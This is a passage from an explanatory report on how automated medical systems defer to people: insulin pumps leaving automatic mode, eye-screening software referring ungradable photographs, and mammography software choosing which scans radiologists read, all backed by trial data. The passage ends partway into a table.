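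Somewhat fewer people in other groups stopped using the pump. Nearly a fifth of first-time users gave up the 670G in the study covered by the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019). *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that 33% had stopped after 12 months, a figure that probably comes from the prospective study *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019).

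The 780G returns control far less often. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 157 people aged 14 to 75. Two thirds of the exits from automatic mode had one of three causes: the user switched it off, a calibration was missing or the sensor had expired. The approved version has a newer sensor that needs no calibration. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* analysed data that 36,303 users of the pump uploaded between September 2021 and December 2022.

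| Pump and users | Time in automatic mode | Exits per week | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670G, children in a trial | 81% | 5.8 | None in 3 months |
| 670G, young people in ordinary use | 51% in month 6 | – | 30% in 6 months |
| 780G, adolescents and adults in a trial | 95% | 1.2 | 3% in 3 months |
| 780G, ordinary use | Over 90% | About 0.7 | – |

The figures for ordinary use of the 780G come from people who uploaded at least ten days of sensor readings. They leave out people who gave up on the pump in the first week, and they include those who gave up later only for the time before they stopped. The figures are strong evidence that exits from automated mode have become rarer, but they provide little information about how many people abandon the pump.

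*Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, published in July 2026, gives better evidence on that point. It followed 80 children and adolescents on a different current pump for six months. Four of them (5%) went back to injections, mainly because they had difficulty accepting the device. With so few patients, the true share could be as high as 12%, still well below the 30% for the 670G. The two studies also differ in clinics and patients, so the better pump may not explain the whole difference.

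Users still have plenty to do in automatic mode. In *Achieving Glycemic Targets in and out‐of‐School* (2026), a study of 1,341 Italian children on the 780G, the pump gave 63% of the insulin automatically on school days. The children or their carers gave the other 37% by hand and entered carbohydrates about five times a day. Because these families make dosing decisions at every meal, they stay in practice for when the pump returns control to them, unlike nurses who rarely take over from an autonomous pump.

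### What exits cost the user

A single exit from automatic mode is usually easy to resolve. The 780G's home screen shows what the user has to do, such as enter a blood sugar reading, and the pump resumes automatic mode once that is done. But 5.8 exits a week add up to about 300 a year, compared with roughly 60 at the rate in the 780G trial and 35 to 40 in ordinary use.

Exits from automated mode add to the other demands on users. *Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, reports that alarms disturb sleep and social life, and that inaccurate sensors set off some of them. It lists sensor errors, finger-prick tests and excess alarms among the main reasons people gave up the 670G. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* also cites cost and supply problems, so exits don't account for every user who stopped.

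The same review describes a diverse group of adults in which 31% never switched on the closed loop. It also reports that people with higher average blood sugar at the start tended to use the algorithm less, possibly because keeping it running felt like too much work, although they had more to gain from it. At home, the patient has to respond each time the system returns control, sometimes in the middle of the night, so a fallback mode that starts too easily can drive away the patients who most need the automation.

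Frequent exits can also be a warning sign. The review suggests that clinics check algorithm use and exits in the first one to three months to find people who are struggling. A clinic could then change the settings or give more training before the patient stops using the pump.

### Extending the pump to younger children

The FDA first approved the 670G only for people aged 14 and over. Forlenza and colleagues tested it on children aged 7 to 13 at eight centres in the United States and one in Israel. Of the 111 who enrolled, 105 completed the trial.

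The children spent the first two weeks in manual mode, which served as the comparison. They stayed in manual mode for six more days while the pump collected data to set personal starting values, then had automatic mode available for about three months. During those three months, each child spent six days and five nights at a hotel or similar site, where staff supervised at least four hours of exercise a day and compared sensor readings with blood tests. Children were enrolled in stages, and a safety board reviewed the data.

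The share of sensor readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 56% to 65%, and the share at or below 70 fell from 4.7% to 3.0%. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.5%. The trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention families in a trial receive.

No child had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by lack of insulin, during the study phase. That phase covered about 10,700 patient-days, or 29 patient-years, so the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about one per child every ten years. The trial could therefore rule out frequent harm of this kind, but not occasional harm.

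In June 2018 the FDA lowered the pump's minimum age to 7, the youngest age in the trial, according to the Endocrine Society. This expansion was based on new evidence about the existing algorithm and did not require retraining a model.

The trial did not cover all children within the new age range. It required an HbA1c below 10% and a need for at least 8 units of insulin a day, which excluded those with the poorest control and those who need very little insulin. Its three months of close supervision also did not reveal that so many young people would later stop using the pump. Studies often leave out pregnant women too, and the Italian study *Sex Differences in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics and Glucose Variability* excluded them from its analysis of the 780G.

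### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's non-binding 2023 guidance covers closed-loop devices in general, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It recommends that manufacturers describe how the response to treatment differs between patients and changes within one patient, for example as a disease progresses or with the time of day. They should also consider disturbances such as meals and other drugs, and test the device under normal and worst-case conditions.

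Because no trial can include every combination, the FDA accepts computer models of patients in addition to, or instead of, some animal and clinical studies, if there is evidence that the models are valid. Like the simulated data suggested for the intensive care pump, these models cover only the problems their builders know about.

Entrance criteria are the information a device needs before it starts automatic control. The children's trial collected six days of data for this purpose. Exit criteria, as the FDA uses the term, are what the device must communicate when automatic control ends. The user should learn why it ended, how much drug the device has delivered and how the patient's readings have changed. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Without that step, a pump could give a correction dose on top of insulin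 that a parent injected an hour earlier.

The definition of fallback mode refers to a detected fault, but the FDA adds that some disturbances in the patient can also make normal control impossible. Designers should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. If a fallback mode depends on the user, the manufacturer should verify that users can do what it requires. This standard is stricter than the handover protocol for the intensive care pump, which did not check whether a nurse was free.

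The FDA also warns that automatic control can hide a patient's decline. An infection may raise a patient's need for insulin, but if the pump keeps blood sugar normal by giving more, the high blood sugar alarm will not sound. The device should therefore show current and past doses as well as blood sugar. The guidance makes no detailed recommendations on machine learning, though manufacturers that use machine learning should explain how the patients in their training and test data represent the intended population.

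### When the patient cannot take over

About a quarter of the exits in the 780G trial happened between midnight and 6 a.m., which Carlson and colleagues defined as night. Those hours make up a quarter of the day, so exits were about as frequent at night as at other times. At 1.2 exits a week, that means roughly one night-time exit every three weeks. If the same share of the 670G's 5.8 exits a week happened at night, there would be about three every two weeks.

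Both trials required another person to be there at night. The 780G trial also excluded people who do not notice when their blood sugar is low, and anyone who had recently had a seizure, a coma or a hospital stay because of it. Low blood sugar can cause confusion and unconsciousness, so the patients least able to take over from the pump were not in the trial. Its clean safety record therefore does not cover an adult who lives alone and gets no warning symptoms.

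Illness can change the dose a patient needs while making the patient less able to work it out. Suppose a boy with influenza needs 1.2 units of background insulin an hour instead of his usual 0.8, and the pump has adapted to this. At 2 a.m. it switches to manual mode and returns to the programmed 0.8, which is safe on an ordinary night. If nobody wakes, he is 2 units short by 7 a.m. If each unit typically lowers his blood sugar by 50 mg/dL, it ends up about 100 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise have been.

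During the day, a child may be with an adult who knows little about diabetes. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* reports that school-aged children often manage much of their own treatment, partly because the adults who look after them change so often. Parents can monitor the readings remotely, but they can't replace a blocked infusion set from work.

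The 780G gives people more time to respond. When it cannot use the sensor readings, it can dose from past insulin use for up to four hours before leaving automatic mode, whereas the intensive care example allowed 15 minutes. If a healthy child's sensor fails at 3 a.m., four hours may let the family sleep until morning. But past insulin use is a poor guide for the boy with influenza, and a longer wait only delays someone checking on him.

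## Eye screening that refers patients it cannot grade

Unlike a home insulin pump, which returns control in the middle of treatment, screening software can stop before it gives any result. The patient then usually has weeks to reach someone who can take over. The most developed example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

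Their trial tested IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. Staff in an ordinary medical practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy. This category includes macular oedema, which is swelling at the centre of the retina.

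### Two gates before a diagnosis

IDx-DR's intended use is the first limit on who can be screened. The FDA authorised it only for adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The trial also excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or lasting vision loss, and anyone who had had laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery. Most of these people need a specialist anyway, so they lose little by missing automated screening.

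An exclusion like this handles a coverage gap without an algorithm. The manufacturer states which patients the device is for, and the clinic sends everyone else for an ordinary eye examination. The clinic sends the software two photographs of each eye, according to the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, so staff have to check the patient's history themselves. Someone whose old diagnosis is missing from the chart can still be screened. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer system, AEYE-DS, is also for people without an earlier diagnosis. Widening the intended use takes new evidence, as it did when the FDA lowered the minimum age for the 670G pump.

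The second gate is a separate algorithm that checks whether the photographs show the right area and have adequate focus, colour balance and exposure. In the trial, the operator could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with drops and try three more times. If those attempts also failed, the result was "insufficient quality". *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinics at Johns Hopkins Medicine refer such patients to an eye specialist, as they do after a positive result. This form of deferral depends on the quality of the photograph, whereas some mammography systems defer cases based on a prediction that the diagnosis will be wrong.

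About 65% of participants had good enough photographs on the first attempt, but 24% of those who got a result needed eye drops first. Without the drops, the software would have given no result for about a quarter of the people in the trial.

### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care practices in the first half of 2017. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a cross-sectional scan of each retina. Three expert readers graded the photographs by majority vote. Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases of retinopathy.

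The table shows the main results. The trial's sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease who get a negative result) come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw counts. The answer rate is the share of cases that a system decides itself.

| Measure | Raw count | Reported result | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 82.5% |
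| Answer rate | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | – |

The manufacturer funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

The sensitivity figure excludes the 33 people whose photographs the software could not grade. Ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 173 of 208, or 83%. If all ten attended an examination that found the disease, sensitivity would be 88%. The figure also excludes 40 people for whom the expert readers had not completed a grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that sensitivity would be 80.7% if the software had been wrong about all 40.

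### Photographs in ordinary clinics

Google's early experience in Thailand shows how much conditions in a clinic affect the share of images that screening software can grade. Fudzilla reports that the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's software. The software rejected about a fifth of the images, partly because nurses often had to take them in poorly lit rooms. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean a long journey and time off work.

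A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between 2018 and 2020, with retina specialists checking every image. The screening detected sight-threatening disease with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

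Newer results show that image-quality checks still vary widely. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, published in March 2025, tested Google's software on 4,537 patients from 45 sites. The software could not grade 20.9% of them for retinopathy, while human graders could not grade 13.1%. At least 351 patients therefore had photographs that people could read but the software rejected.

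*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study from September 2025, reports the opposite problem. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the software rejected only four of these. It gave a result for the other 46, including all 21 with cataract, a clouding of the lens, so its answer rate of over 99% was a weakness. The software also detected only 79% of disease that needed referral and 27% of macular oedema, though the missed disease may have been in eyes with clear photographs.

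Reported answer rates also depend on whom a study counts. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), researchers in Liberia photographed 1,589 people, then excluded 232 whose eye conditions prevented a good photograph. They report that 88.3% of the remaining 1,357 had at least one gradable eye. Those people make up only 75.4% of everyone photographed, and some of them had a second eye that nobody could assess.

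### Why ungradable patients are different

Cataract is a common reason that a photograph cannot be graded. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, 69% of the ungradable images taken without drops came from eyes with a clouded lens, and 37 eyes needed urgent cataract surgery. Small pupils, another cause, become more common with age and can result from diabetic nerve damage. In advanced retinopathy, damaged vessels can also bleed into the gel that fills the eye, and the blood can hide the disease.

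People with ungradable photographs tend to be older and sicker. Their average age was 72 in *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* reports that they were also poorer, more often from ethnic minorities and more likely to have each of the illnesses studied.

The pattern was similar in the IDx-DR trial, where 48% of the 73 people who could not be fully analysed had a clouded lens or one that could not be assessed, compared with 10% of the others. Of the 73, 47% were Black, compared with 28% of the others. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race. The 73 include the 40 people without an expert grading, so the software's image-quality check does not account for the whole gap.

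It is less certain that patients with ungradable photographs have more sight-threatening retinopathy. The strongest sign that they do comes from a programme in which ophthalmologists graded the photographs. *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh* (Bonilla-Escobar, Eibel and colleagues, 2024) reports that 12.6% of the 317 patients examined within a year of an ungradable result had sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 5.6% in all screening examinations. But only a third of the patients with ungradable results came back, and those who had noticed a problem may have been more likely to do so. If none of those who did not come back had the disease, the rate among all patients with ungradable results would be 4.3%.

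*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of a programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, concludes that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among patients with ungradable images who later had a full examination. Of these 799 patients, 2.6% had proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and 2.9% had macular oedema. However, another 24% had a diagnosis code that did not specify severity.

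The evidence on other eye problems is clearer. In Pittsburgh, 64% of the ungradable patients who returned had an abnormal finding, including cataract in 36% and glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in 13%. An ungradable photograph is a useful warning sign in itself, because most of these patients needed a specialist's attention even if their retinas were healthy.

### How missed appointments lower sensitivity

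Suppose 100 people with retinopathy attend screening. The software cannot grade ten of them, and it detects the disease in 81 of the other 90. Its reported sensitivity is 81/90, or 90%. For the whole group, sensitivity also depends on whether the ten see a specialist:

sensitivity for the whole group = (1 − u) × s + u × a

Here u is the share of people with the disease whom the software cannot grade, s is its sensitivity for the others, and a is the share of ungradable patients who attend an examination. The formula assumes that the examination always finds the disease. In the example, overall sensitivity is 81% if none of the ten attend, 86% if half do and 91% if all do.

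The table shows how the result changes with the share of ungradable patients, assuming the software still detects 90% of the disease in gradable patients.

| Ungradable share | None attend | Half attend | All attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, as in the IDx-DR trial | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| 10%, as in the example | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| 21%, as in the Indian study of Google's software | 71% | 82% | 92% |

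Rejecting more photographs can thus raise sensitivity slightly if everyone attends, but lower it a great deal if nobody does.

Attendance at specialist appointments is often poor. In the Pittsburgh programme, 25% of patients with ungradable results saw a specialist within six months, compared with 42% of those whose photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy. The example above counts every positive result as a success, but these patients must attend an appointment to be treated. At Pittsburgh's rates, about 34 of the 81 people with positive results and two or three of the ten with ungradable results would attend, or about 37 of the original 100. The true figure may be somewhat higher because the records can miss visits to outside clinics.

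Accuracy studies can hide this loss. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a 2026 Danish study, excluded patients who did not attend the follow-up screening. Researchers had no examination to compare these patients' results with, so the reported sensitivity describes only the patients who attended.

Contacting patients quickly may help them attend follow-up. In a study of 3,121 examinations in the same programme, patients whom staff contacted within 30 days were more likely to attend (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, 2026). The pattern was similar among the 400 ungradable examinations in a separate analysis, but it was not statistically significant. A trial in Rwanda provides better evidence that speed helps. In that trial, 51.5% of patients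 who received their AI-supported result immediately attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for human grading.

Screening programmes can also arrange the next examination themselves. When Scotland's programme cannot grade a patient's photographs, it examines the patient with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light. *A Datasheet for the INSIGHT Birmingham, Solihull, and Black Country Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a similar arrangement in England. The patient may still miss the appointment, but does not have to find a specialist.

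### Clear photographs of other diseases

A sharp, well-exposed photograph may show a disease that IDx-DR was not designed to find. The FDA warns patients not to rely on the device for any disease except diabetic retinopathy.

Some other diseases will still lead to a referral. IDx-DR has separate detectors for signs of retinopathy, including tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A blocked retinal vein also causes bleeding, so the software might report it as retinopathy. The wrong label would do little harm, because a specialist would examine the patient. The software is more likely to miss glaucoma, which enlarges the hollow, or "cup", in the optic nerve, because an enlarged cup is not one of these signs.

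In the pivotal trial, expert readers found an enlarged cup in 11 participants, and the software gave six of them a negative result. It also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 people with deposits or tissue loss that can indicate age-related macular degeneration. Some of those with positive results may also have had retinopathy, and the software may have responded to that instead. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six people with enlarged cups and negative results had glaucoma, but stress that the trial was not designed to measure this.

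Human graders screening for retinopathy can also report signs of other eye diseases. The Pittsburgh ophthalmologists did so in 14.3% of examinations, most often for suspected glaucoma. Replacing these graders with software that reports only retinopathy would lose these findings. The harm to patients is uncertain, because many of the findings were only suspicions, and Abràmoff and colleagues point out that there is no widespread evidence that early detection of glaucoma is effective.

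The trial offers almost no evidence about rare eye diseases. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, there is a 92% chance that none of the 819 people analysed had it. Disease can also lie outside the photograph. The expert readers' images covered more than twice the area of the software's images, and a newer handheld version covers even less, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

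Simple checks outside the software catch some of these patients. The Thai programme referred people with poor eyesight whatever their photographs showed. *Understanding LumineticsCore Diagnostic Results*, a patient leaflet for IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore), advises anyone with blurred vision to see a specialist right away, even after a negative result. But early glaucoma usually causes no symptoms and leaves central vision intact. A patient who has it could therefore pass the eyesight test, get a negative result and have no reason to see a specialist before the next screening.

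## Mammography systems that choose which scans people read

Eye-screening software refers patients whose photographs it can't grade, but breast-screening software chooses scans by its own estimate of how likely cancer is, so it may pass even a clear image to a person. Someone must decide how low that estimate has to be before a scan gets less human attention, or none.

Screening programmes are interested in these systems because reading mammograms takes so much staff time. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that double reading finds more cancers but roughly doubles the work. The UK also uses two readers, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a 30% shortage of radiologists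 there, which it projects will reach 40% by 2028.

### One reader, two readers or none

The more cautious option uses the software's score only to decide how many radiologists read each scan. At least one radiologist reads every scan, so the software's answer rate, meaning the share of scans it decides alone, is zero. A less cautious option lets the software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist, which can raise the answer rate above 60%.

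Metaplastic carcinoma accounts for fewer than 1% of breast cancers, and on a mammogram it can have the smooth, round outline of a harmless lump. If the software gives such a scan a low score, one person reads it instead of two under the cautious option. Under the bolder one, nobody reads it, and the tumour goes unnoticed until the woman feels it or attends the next screening round.

A score can also be used to give some women more human attention. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study in which Dembrower and colleagues applied two score thresholds to scans from 547 Swedish women with breast cancer and 6,817 without. No radiologist would read scans that scored below the lower threshold. Women whose scans scored above the upper threshold would get extra tests, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), even if two radiologists had found nothing.

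The ScreenTrustMRI trial has since tested extra imaging. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among women with negative mammograms whom the software rated as high risk, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high in those who had an MRI scan as in those who did not. A wrong score is less dangerous in this role, because a false alarm leads to an unneeded scan, and a woman whose tumour the software wrongly rates as low risk still gets the ordinary double reading, though she gains nothing from the software.

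### What it costs to pass a scan on

Learned deferral treats the choice as an optimisation problem. For each scan x, a rule r(x) equals 0 if the software keeps the scan and 1 if it passes the scan to a person. Developers look for the rule with the lowest expected cost:

L(r) = E[(1 − r(x)) × ℓ_AI + r(x) × (ℓ_H + c)]

Here ℓ_AI is the harm from the software's errors on scans it keeps, ℓ_H is the harm from human errors on scans it passes on, and c is the cost of a reading. E is the average over all patients. Unlike the rule that refers a case when the expected harm of an error exceeds the burden of a review, this formula counts the reviewer's mistakes.

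Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The software clears scans that score below a threshold and passes the others to one radiologist, who misses one cancer in five. The losses in the table are in units of one reading, with a missed cancer counted as 500 and a false alarm as zero.

| Scans the software clears | Cancers among them | Software's errors | Radiologist's errors | Reading | Total cost |
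|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 500 | 5,900 | 5,000 | 11,400 |
| 70% | 3 | 1,500 | 5,700 | 3,000 | 10,200 |
| 90% | 12 | 6,000 | 4,800 | 1,000 | 11,800 |

An answer rate of 70% gives the lowest loss. Raising it to 90% saves another 2,000 readings, but the software clears nine more scans with cancer, and the radiologist would have found the cancer in about seven of them. For a single scan with a probability p of cancer, the expected loss is 500p if the software clears it and 100p + 1 if the radiologist reads it, so the software should pass the scan to the radiologist if p is above 0.25%.

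The best threshold depends on a value judgement about how many readings are worth doing to avoid one missed cancer. If missing a cancer is judged as bad as doing 2,000 readings, the best of the four answer rates is 50%, and the threshold for a single scan falls to about 0.06%. Like a rule based on expected harm, the formula uses error rates from past cases, so if those include no metaplastic carcinomas, it leaves out the harm of missing one.

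### Two studies on past scans

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) applied this principle in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, is an add-on to an existing diagnostic model. It uses the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past patient. From these it learns the score ranges in which it was better to follow the clinicians, and it defers to them in those ranges.

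On past scans from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration (a further decision when the two readers disagree), while missing no more cancers. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial models tested, so the benefit depends on the underlying model.

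CoDoC uses only the AI's score, not the image, to decide whether a person should read a scan. This makes it easy to add to a product whose inner workings are secret, but it also means that two scans with the same score are always handled the same way, even if one resembles thousands of training scans and the other resembles none.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) called their approach decision referral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The software triages the scans it is confident about and refers the uncertain ones to a radiologist. Health Imaging reports that the team used 1,193,197 past examinations and that Leibig works for Vara, which sells breast-screening software. The table gives the results reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* for an external test set of 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans.

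| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The radiologist and software together did better than the radiologist alone, although the software alone did worse. This is possible because many of the software's errors were on scans where its predictions were uncertain, and the radiologist decided those instead. The software could have cleared 63% of the scans as normal.

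Both studies were simulations that used recorded decisions, so no radiologist worked with the software. Screening had found all the cancers in Leibig's test sets. Such a test can show which known cancers the software would have missed, but it cannot identify cancers that both radiologists and the software miss.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested the cautious option on women as they came for screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

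The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to one radiologist. This averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44% reduction the trial measured.

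The table combines the final results with the detection rates in Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
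| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are the important test of safety, because software could find more cancers at screening by detecting slow-growing tumours while missing dangerous ones. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI support. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just under the 20% limit, so the trial met its target, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

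The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that radiologists found at screening. The rates imply about 75 more screen-detected cancers in the AI group but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ tumours, which are more likely to stay harmless, and this counts against overdiagnosis as the main explanation.

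The software also seems to have improved detection in women with extremely dense breasts, whose tissue can hide a tumour. Sensitivity in this group was 71.1% with AI support and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

### Results from other programmes

Studies in Denmark and Germany also found gains with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after AI was introduced in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the share of women recalled for more tests was almost the same.

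These comparisons are weaker than MASAI because nobody assigned the women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, in which radiologists chose whether to open each scan in the AI viewer, so the two groups of scans may have differed from the start. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised studies and found a 22% higher detection rate with AI (95% interval 8% to 37%). Three randomised or paired trials, including MASAI, together showed a 13% higher rate (interval 17% lower to 55% higher).

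A Spanish study went further and let the software exclude low-risk scans from human reading. It included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024, and AuntMinnie covered it under the title *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. But finding more cancers at screening doesn't show that software can safely clear scans on its own. If nobody reads a cleared scan, a missed cancer is recognized only when it appears later, so this approach needs the kind of follow-up that MASAI had.

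The British health service is testing the cautious option, in which a specialist still sees every scan, on a larger scale. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a study of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites to find out whether most scans need only one specialist when AI assists.

### A rare cancer inside a good average

Even a trial as large as MASAI contains few rare cancers. The AI group had about 420 cancers in all, so a subtype that makes up 1% of breast cancers would have affected about four women. If AI-supported reading had missed all four instead of finding them at the usual rate, overall sensitivity would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

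To support a claim of 90% sensitivity for a cancer subtype, radiologists must detect 29 cancers of that subtype without missing any. If the subtype makes up 1% of cancers, an AI group would need about 365,000 women to include that many, at the cancer rate in MASAI. The British trial could just about reach this number if half of its women have AI-assisted reading, but pathologists would also have to record the subtype and someone would have to analyse it separately.

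*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines how such groups go unnoticed. One example is a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain (the treatment for a collapsed lung), and only 0.77 for those without one. The label "collapsed lung" covered both groups, and the model did worse on the patients whom doctors had not yet treated.

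The same thing can happen with "breast cancer". Suppose developers compare two versions of the software on a test set with 950 typical cancers and 50 of a rare subtype.

| Version | Typical cancers found | Rare subtype found | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 874 of 950 (92%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 89.4% |
| New | 893 of 950 (94%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 90.3% |

The new version finds only half as many of the rare cancers, but its average is better, so a developer who looks only at the last column would release it.

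*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two real versions on Norwegian data and shows a milder form of this pattern. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave it to 93.5% and 44.5%. The update therefore improved detection of cancers that radiologists already find, with no measurable gain for those they miss. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some of those tumours were probably not visible at screening, so a second reader would not have found them all.

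The software's average performance also differs between programmes. Ciurescu and colleagues combined 14 studies of software reading mammograms on its own and found an average area under the ROC curve of 0.890, but they estimate that a new study could get anything from 0.731 to 0.960. They conclude that each programme should validate the software locally. This would reveal a poor match with the clinic's scanners or population, but a single clinic has even fewer rare cancers than a trial.

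### Confidence without familiarity

The software is often no less confident about a woman with a rare cancer than about other women, so a deferral rule may not protect her. Suppose a model has learned that ragged edges and fine specks of calcium are signs of cancer. It might give a metaplastic tumour with a smooth edge and no specks a score of 0.1% because both signs are absent. The score reflects how far the scan lies from the boundary between "cancer" and "no cancer", not how many similar scans the model has learned from.

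*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Stochastic uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data. For example, among 1,000 women with almost identical scans, some have cancer and some do not. Collecting more of the same data will not remove this uncertainty. Knowledge uncertainty comes from a lack of similar patients in the data. Ordinary training teaches a neural network to express stochastic uncertainty but not knowledge uncertainty.

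A system can use several methods to decide when a person should look at a scan, and each has its own blind spot.

| Method | A person reads the scan if | Cases it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
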